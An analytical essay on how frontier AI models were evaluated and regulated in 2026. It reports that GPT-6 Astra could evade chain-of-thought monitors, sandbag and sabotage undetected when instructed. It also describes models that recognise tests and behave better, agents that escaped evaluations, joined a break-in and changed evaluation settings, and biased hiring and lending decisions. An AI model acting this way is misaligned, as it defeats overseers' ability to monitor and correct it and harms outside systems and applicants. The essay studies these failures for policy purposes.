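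### How OpenAI evaluated GPT-6 Astra for cyberattacks

OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into categories and sets two thresholds, High and Critical. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity can find unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them. It needs suitable tools and access, but doesn't need a human to direct it at every stage.

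On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, which was still in development. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) bases that conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on expert judgement. By the time OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it had concluded that the model was its first to reach the Critical level. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. A perfect score is good evidence that a model is very capable, but it can't show how much more the model could do.

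The company then had to show that its safeguards were strong enough. These are some of its results:

| Test | Earlier model | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Resisted malicious instructions hidden in outside content | 96.23% | 99.79% |
| Went beyond its authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible | 48% | 0% |
| Serious misconduct flagged in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks | – | About half as often |

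The improvement in the first row is large, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed is

1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.88

so OpenAI also needs to notice people who keep trying. A result of 0% has a similar limit. A model that passed 100 runs without a failure could still fail up to about 3% of the time.

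Models like Astra write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI uses software to check this "chain of thought" for signs of misconduct. Astra was harder to monitor this way than its predecessor, because it was better at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI notes that the model was following instructions in these tests, and that it broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor.

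OpenAI released the model despite its Critical rating, but the rating led the company to monitor every use that involves tools, inside and outside the company, and to encrypt copies of the model. Staff could use a version only after it had passed an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. As it had announced before the launch, OpenAI first gave the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a limited group of testers. Anthropic also splits access. Its *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards against risky work in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of protection.

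OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests, judged the safeguards and made the decision. It had strong commercial reasons to release the model. But it published the unfavourable result about monitoring and has kept the card up to date. Within three weeks it corrected some wrong health scores from a misconfigured test and added a warning that finding no failures doesn't prove a model reliable. By comparison, Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check still contains claims that the pilot disproved.

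The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI development.

### Who tests, and on what terms

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, test models under agreements with developers. CAISI's first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, were voluntary and covered access to models before and after release. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the UK institute tested the model's alignment and how easily monitors could follow its reasoning, and the non-profit Apollo Research also tested its alignment.

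METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face incident, specialises in testing how well models perform long tasks and AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's tests of models that were already public. Such tests don't require a developer's cooperation, but the results come too late to influence the release. METR also works confidentially with companies, in which case the public may see only a redacted report.

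The biosecurity organisation SecureBio has published unusually clear details of its access to GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access |
| 30 October | It delivers preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions, close to the final product |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
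| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |

SecureBio had 18 days for testing, including a week with the versions closest to release. In one version, OpenAI had switched off the software that screens conversations about biology so that testers could see whether the model itself would refuse dangerous requests. SecureBio found that this version rarely refused in a test about evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every time.

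The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so a tester with only a customer's access would have found nothing wrong. The fault would have mattered only when the outer safeguards failed. Access to the right version helped more here than extra time would have. But OpenAI chose what to supply, and an evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill may hesitate to ask for more.

### When a model recognises a test

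Drivers slow down when they see a speed camera, and a model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but only 0.5% of the tests it recognises, and that it recognises 80% of tests. Testers will measure

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4%

which is less than a third of the true rate. Now suppose the next version behaves exactly the same but recognises 95% of tests. The measured rate falls to about 0.7%, and the developer could honestly report that misconduct had halved.

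Models' awareness that they are being tested is a problem for the 2026 results. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from OpenAI's system card reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was in an evaluation than the previous model did. In an October report on one of its own tests, the UK AI Security Institute says that when it replayed the scenario, Anthropic's newer Claude models attacked an outside target less often, but also said more often that they were being tested. Part of the drop in attacks may therefore be due to the models recognizing the test.

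The institute's replays are also evidence against a simple version of the explanation that models misbehave because they mistake reality for a game. Telling the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test did not reduce the attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Either a model can misbehave without making that mistake, or this one may not have believed what the testers told it.

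OpenAI counts how often a model reasons in writing about how someone will grade or monitor it. The count misses cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't write that down, and Astra's growing control over its written reasoning makes such omissions more likely. OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks is appealing because tests built from ordinary work are harder to recognise. The best check is what a model does after release, when there is no test to recognise, but some abilities are too dangerous to discover that way.

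### Tests that reached real systems

Several cybersecurity evaluations in 2026 caused incidents. The July break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face began with OpenAI agents taking part in a test. In its August report, METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI says that a few agents also reached its research computers and changed evaluation settings there.

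Anthropic disclosed four cases between July and September in which Claude models entered real outside systems during tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic attributed the cases to both the mistake and the models, which had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions. In a July incident at the UK institute, a Claude model with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off acted against a real software project. The institute says no harm resulted.

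Anthropic's cases show that a model can mistake a test for a real situation, or the reverse. The first error produces results that reflect how the model normally behaves, but the second can lead it to do real damage. Training a model on thousands of artificial tasks may encourage it to assume that every situation is artificial.

The incidents also suggest that testing can be a dangerous part of AI development. Testers often remove safeguards to see what a model can do, so a leak from a test can be worse than misuse of the finished product. Outside evaluators, including government institutes, need secure computers as much as they need expertise.

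OpenAI responded with stricter isolation and a new evaluation based on the Hugging Face case, which is the source of the fall from 48% to 0% in the table. The result is encouraging, but a test modelled on one incident mainly shows that the same incident is less likely to happen again. These measures evidently did not end the problem. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment.

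### What the law requires

Four sets of rules cover frontier developers. Only those of the EU and California are fully in force.

| Law | In force | Independent testing or audit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | Expected under the code of practice, with exceptions | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
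| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Not required, but large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million |

The EU imposes the broadest duties on developers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

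A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it write a safety framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. They also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but developers that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

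California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a report with each release. The state can fine a large company for breaking its published promises, which it couldn't do when such frameworks were voluntary. The company may still weaken those promises, as several did in 2026, if it publishes the revised framework with its reasons. New York's act is similar but generally requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

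Illinois went further with the act Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the disclosure rules and whistleblower protections take effect first, and the framework and audit requirements a year later. New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement, but the state removed it after months of negotiation and heavy industry lobbying, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

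The NYU centre describes the Illinois requirement as an audit of whether companies comply with their own standards. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls it an audit "of AI models", which makes it sound stronger than it is. If a developer's framework promises two weeks of biological testing, the auditor can check that the two weeks took place, but can't fail the developer for not promising six. The results will be public, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026), so a weak framework will at least be visible. That is better than California's scheme for auditors, which lets a client keep a report to itself.

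The laws may also miss important models. California defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, including later rounds of training. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were below that threshold, many of them far below, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on an article by Anthropic's chief science officer. If so, the developer of a leading model might not have to report on it to California. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but a less open company could stop publishing them.

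Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws around the world assumed more capable AI would come from ever larger training runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. The EU's training-compute threshold is a tenth of California's, and EU regulators can also designate a model that falls below it. California's technology department must consider each year whether the state's definitions need updating.

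The July incidents show another gap. California's definition of a reportable "critical safety incident" mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. A break-in that hurts nobody would probably count only if the model had deceived its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Regulators should hear about an evaluation that gets out of control, because it is an early warning.

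### A single yardstick for all models

Thresholds based on computing power are easy to check but go out of date as developers learn to build more capable models with less of it. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare how well their models predict text and use the comparison to inform shared safety standards. Each developer could commit not to cross a common limit until it was better able to understand and monitor its models.

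A language model learns first by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Testers can measure how well it predicts text it has not seen before. If the model gives the correct token at position i a probability of pᵢ, its average loss over N tokens and its perplexity are

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

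A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values are better for both measures. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI measured its models on its internal source code, where GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99. That is a perplexity of about 2.7 if the loss uses natural logarithms.

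The measure doesn't max out as ExploitBench did, and it reflects efficiency improvements that a limit on computing power would miss. A freshly pretrained model also has little opportunity to underperform on purpose. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR calling the measure a natural metric for limits of this kind.

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with his own company's figures and three objections. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) starts from the fact that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks such as writing code. It compares four OpenAI models using a score that combines many capability tests. The figures here come from 凤凰网科技 and *The Case Against a Single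 AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower (better) than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. OpenAI's own chart supports this, and Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The limit would therefore have detected very little of the change in models during the period when they learned to reason.

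Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could evade the limit, with almost no drawback, by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. His third is that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its training tasks contributed to some of the recent incidents.

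The first objection rules out using loss alone. But Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements", so his position is closer to Kaplan's than the headlines suggest. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people worry about, but they can also be manipulated. A developer can test a model half-heartedly, and Astra could hide its abilities when told to. A combination would be harder to cheat than any one measure, because a model with a low loss but an unexpectedly poor test score would look suspicious.

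Losses are also hard to compare across companies, partly because their models can split text into tokens differently. If two models each have a total loss of 250 on a 1,000-character passage, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 1.0 and 1.25. Dividing by characters instead fixes this, giving 0.25 for both. Choosing a text to test them on is harder, because rivals can't use OpenAI's private code, and any public text may already be in someone's training data. A neutral body could keep a secret test text, but it would need access to each company's unreleased models.

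OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people, and want developers to show they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. As Constantin points out, they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

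## Scoring rules and frontier evaluations compared

Altman and Brockman's limits would apply to a model however people used it, whereas most rules on automated scoring apply to a particular use, such as ranking job applicants, regardless of the software.

| | Scoring rules | Frontier evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| What they examine | A use | A model |
| Harm | Frequent, to one person at a time | Rare, possibly to thousands of people at once |
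| Evidence | Outcomes for real people | Staged tests |
| Timing | Mostly after use begins | Mostly before release |
| Who can complain | The person scored | Hardly anyone outside the company |
| Remedy | Corrected data, a new decision, damages | Stronger safeguards, limited access, a delayed release |
| How people game them | Adding a nominal reviewer, hiding a poor audit | Testing half-heartedly, loosening a threshold |

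The division has exceptions. The EU will require developers to assess hiring software before selling it, and frontier laws require some incident reports after release.

### What a clean test record proves

A lender can measure unequal results directly because it has a record of every decision. Suppose it approves 60% of 5,000 applicants in one group and 57% of 5,000 in another. The gap is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 4.9 points. The lender still has to find out why the gap exists, but chance is an unlikely explanation.

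A developer testing whether its model will help with a biological weapon hopes to have no failures to count. If the model fails each independent trial with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean trials, the true failure rate could still be 0.3%. At that rate, a model that received a million such requests would fail about 3,000 times. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million clean trials.

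Trials are often less independent than the formula assumes. If the 1,000 trials are 50 rewordings of each of 20 scenarios, and the model treats all rewordings of a scenario alike, the developer has effectively run 20 trials. A result of no failures would then be compatible with a failure rate of 14%.

A model that recognises tests weakens the evidence further. Let r be the share of trials it recognises, and suppose it always behaves well in those. Only the remaining trials count:

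p ≤ 3 ÷ ((1 − r) × n)

If r is 0.89, 1,000 clean trials count as only 110, and the limit rises from 0.3% to 2.7%. A clean record shows nothing about how the model behaves outside tests if it recognises every test.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, a study covering hiring, lending and medicine, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five current models sets of applications that were identical except for the names. They later showed each model the request it had received and asked what it had been for. The models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, compared with 2% when the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality.

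Test recognition is therefore a problem for scoring rules too. An old credit scorecard can't distinguish an auditor's test from a customer's application, but a language model that ranks applicants might. The study couldn't show that recognition changed the models' behaviour, because they ranked candidates equally both when the candidates were identical and when they differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood.

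### Refused loans and catastrophes

A lender refused Maria a loan because of a stranger's debt. She knows she was refused, and she can spot the wrong entry faster than any regulator. Notice and appeal work well here because they use what she knows while the lender can still reverse its decision. They have limits even in her case. As Krafft and colleagues point out, an explanation doesn't tell someone whether the system's designers took proper care to reduce bias.

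If terrorists used a model to plan an attack, there would be nobody to notify beforehand. The victims might never have used the model, and no appeal could undo their deaths. The threat of damages is also weaker. If a developer with $50 billion in assets took a risk that could cause $1 trillion of harm, no court could collect more than the $50 billion, so a company that cared only about money would treat the harm as a twentieth of its real size. Kolt (2024) argues for regulating AI developers partly because they are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause, and partly because they are under pressure to outpace competitors.

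Risk regulation tries to reduce harm across a whole population before it happens. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, accepts that this approach may suit AI reasonably well but warns that it deals poorly with harms that are hard to quantify and can dismiss severe injuries to a few people if the public as a whole benefits. It usually doesn't compensate people who are injured. It also tends to assume that people will use a technology and that regulators only need to fix its problems. These warnings apply equally to Canada's risk levels for benefit software and to frontier evaluations.

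Two laws have changed since Kaminski wrote. She criticised the draft EU AI Act for giving individuals no rights, and the final version includes a right to an explanation. Colorado kept individual appeals but dropped impact assessments, which would have covered people as a group.

Frontier tests can't show whether a scoring system is biased, because they measure the most a model can do when experts push it. Bias shows up in what the model does on average with ordinary applications. A model that is useless for planning a cyberattack may still rank women below equally qualified men, and testers would find that only by comparing groups of applicants.

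### Do the two compete?

One view is that attention to possible catastrophes takes money, expertise and legislators' time away from people whom software is already harming. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) makes a related argument about research, comparing a standard list of AI safety problems with real failures.

- In 2018 one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to identify her, but federal investigators put the crash down to an "inadequate safety culture". Managers could check recordings of their test drivers and rarely did.
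- A Texas cancer centre invested $62 million over five years in an IBM system for recommending treatment. Privacy law kept patient records out of reach, so the system learned from guidelines and journal articles instead. No doctor ever trusted it enough to use it on a patient.

Raji and Dobbe conclude that safety researchers concentrate on what a developer controls, such as a model's training, and neglect the organisations around it. Dobbe (2025) returned to the subject in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the International AI Safety Report.

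The 2026 testing incidents support part of Raji and Dobbe's argument. Anthropic's misconfigured tests are the kind of engineering mistake they describe, but better management alone would not correct the models' reckless behavior.

There is less support for the claim that scoring rules and frontier rules compete for resources. Colorado's impact assessments and New York's audit requirement for frontier developers were both dropped after companies objected, so business opposition seems to have hurt both kinds of rules more than competition between them. Legislators' time is limited, though. California already had a frontier law in force while its bill on audits of scoring software still awaited a vote, but nobody can say whether the law delayed the bill.

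Supporters of frontier rules correctly argue that scoring rules can't cover dangerous abilities at all. Scoring rules bind an organisation that makes a decision about an applicant, a worker or a claimant. A criminal who uses a model to write malware makes no such decision and won't notify anyone. The developer is often the only party that can act in time.

Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, objects that risk management can't prevent harms that nobody can know in advance. She thinks some harm is inevitable while society learns about the technology, and she prefers rules for specific uses. This makes sense for hiring software, where early mistakes are bearable and regulators can learn from them. It is much less convincing for biological weapons, because developers have foreseen that threat well enough to write tests for it, and the first disaster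 would do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn.

A third position is that both kinds of rule need the same institutions, above all auditors with a right to see what they need. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, cover bias audits and tests for dangerous abilities together. They distinguish three main kinds of access:

- **Black-box:** the auditor can only send inputs and read the outputs.
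- **White-box:** she can also examine the model's internal workings and retrain it to look for hidden abilities.
- **Outside-the-box:** she gets the training data, documentation and results of the company's own tests.

According to Casper and colleagues, a system can pass a simple discrimination test while its underlying reasoning stays biased. Even limited access to the model's workings helps auditors detect this. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a 2026 study of mortgage decisions, measured how strongly a model preferred approval to denial, which an auditor couldn't tell from the answer alone. Casper and colleagues also warned that black-box auditors can't study a model separately from its filters. When SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra, it found the fault only in a version without the filter, which supports this warning.

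*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* emphasizes the merits of black-box access more. Such access shows how the actual system behaves and carries fewer risks than deeper access, so every audit should have at least that much. The two papers are compatible, because this one sets a minimum and the other explains why that minimum often isn't enough.

The most useful kind of access depends on the harm. The researchers who exposed the health-cost score needed patients' later medical records and could have managed without the code. SecureBio needed an unfiltered model and had no use for records of past decisions. One agency could do both jobs under the same legal powers and independence rules, but it would need different staff for each. It might also assign its best staff to whichever harm frightened politicians most, which is a version of the first group's worry.

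Ragnedda and Ruiu propose four questions for audits of consequential systems: who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits and who is harmed by errors, and who can contest the result. Frontier evaluations do poorly by these criteria because the developer defines the problem and profits from the release, while the public shares the risk and has no formal way to contest the decision.

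### When a general model does the scoring

Both sets of rules apply when an employer gives a general-purpose model 500 CVs and asks for the best 20. The developer may have tested the model thoroughly for dangerous abilities without checking how it ranks job applicants. Each party's duties depend on who turned the model into a hiring tool.

| Who | EU, from December 2027 | Colorado, from January 2027 |
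|---|---|---|
| Developer of the general model | High-risk duties if it presents the model as suitable for such uses | Documentation, if it offered the model for such decisions |
| Vendor that builds a hiring tool on the model | Conformity assessment and other high-risk duties | Documentation, and possible liability for discrimination |
| Employer that uses the vendor's tool | Notice, human oversight and an explanation on request | Notice, an account of the software's role, data correction and human review |
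| Employer that sets up the model itself | The vendor's duties as well as its own | The same duties, often without documents from the developer |

A lender that uses a general model to assess borrowers is in much the same position, though it must also follow credit law.

The top row is the most disputed. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its developer presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising suggested otherwise. DLA Piper (2026) notes that many developers market their general products for recruitment and human resources. The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version won't bind the courts.

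Colorado is easier on developers. The Colorado General Assembly's act excludes chatbots that nobody markets, configures or intends for consequential decisions, if the usage policy forbids such decisions. The law firm ZwillGen expects most general-purpose chatbots to fall outside the act for this reason. An employer that sets one up to rank applicants probably loses the exclusion, because it has configured the chatbot for a consequential decision. The employer then owes applicants everything in the table, but a developer that never offered the model for hiring owes the employer no documentation and isn't liable under the act for any resulting discrimination. A rejected applicant could find out what was in her file but could learn very little about the model used to assess it.

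### What recent tests found

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to give candidates a phone interview. Each model saw 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the candidate's name was typically Black or typically White. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, more than the 1.6 points an earlier field experiment found among human recruiters at 108 large American companies. Every model released since 2024 either showed no reliable gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Most of the newer models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. An employer could therefore reverse the direction of its bias by changing models.

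The five models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study did better. Over 40,726 requests, none of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a reliable difference after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. When the models ranked four job candidates, any racial penalty was at most about 0.05 places, less than the 0.11 places a candidate gained by being listed first. For lending and medical cases, the rankings were too imprecise to rule out a small penalty.

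The worst results come from mortgages. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 real applications that lenders had refused. Each model received every application twice, once with the applicant's actual neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to a minority, and once with a mostly White neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. Three of the four models refused applications more often with the actual neighbourhood. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications with the actual neighbourhood and 34.0% with the White one.

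The fourth model, from Mistral, made nearly the same decisions for both versions, but it usually listed more reasons for refusal for the minority neighbourhood. A longer list gives an applicant more to fix before applying again. An audit of approval rates would not have shown this difference. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood didn't reliably narrow the gap and sometimes widened it.

These models are far too small to fall under frontier laws, and larger ones might do better. But a lender might well choose a small model, because it is free to download and runs on a single chip. The researchers also gave the models the minority share of each neighbourhood's population, which a careful lender would leave out.

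Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names more than any other model that Gao and colleagues tested, and it penalised minority neighbourhoods more than any other that Agarwal and colleagues tested. A single fairness grade for the model would be wrong for at least one of these uses.

Some faults have little to do with the applicant's race or sex. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), which started from 2,245 CVs written by people, reports that models acting as recruiters favour CVs they wrote themselves. A candidate might lose a job because she used a different chatbot from the employer's, or none. New York's impact ratios would reveal this only if one group used the favoured chatbot more than another. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that assertive language in job adverts lowered six models' scores for female candidates. The effect came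 mainly from labels stating each candidate's group, so it may be smaller with ordinary CVs.

An employer can test for much of this before it rejects anyone. It can run the same CVs through its own prompt under different names and in a different order, thousands of times if necessary, which it could never do with a human recruiter. It would need to repeat the test whenever the model changed. New York requires a new audit only once a year, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra.
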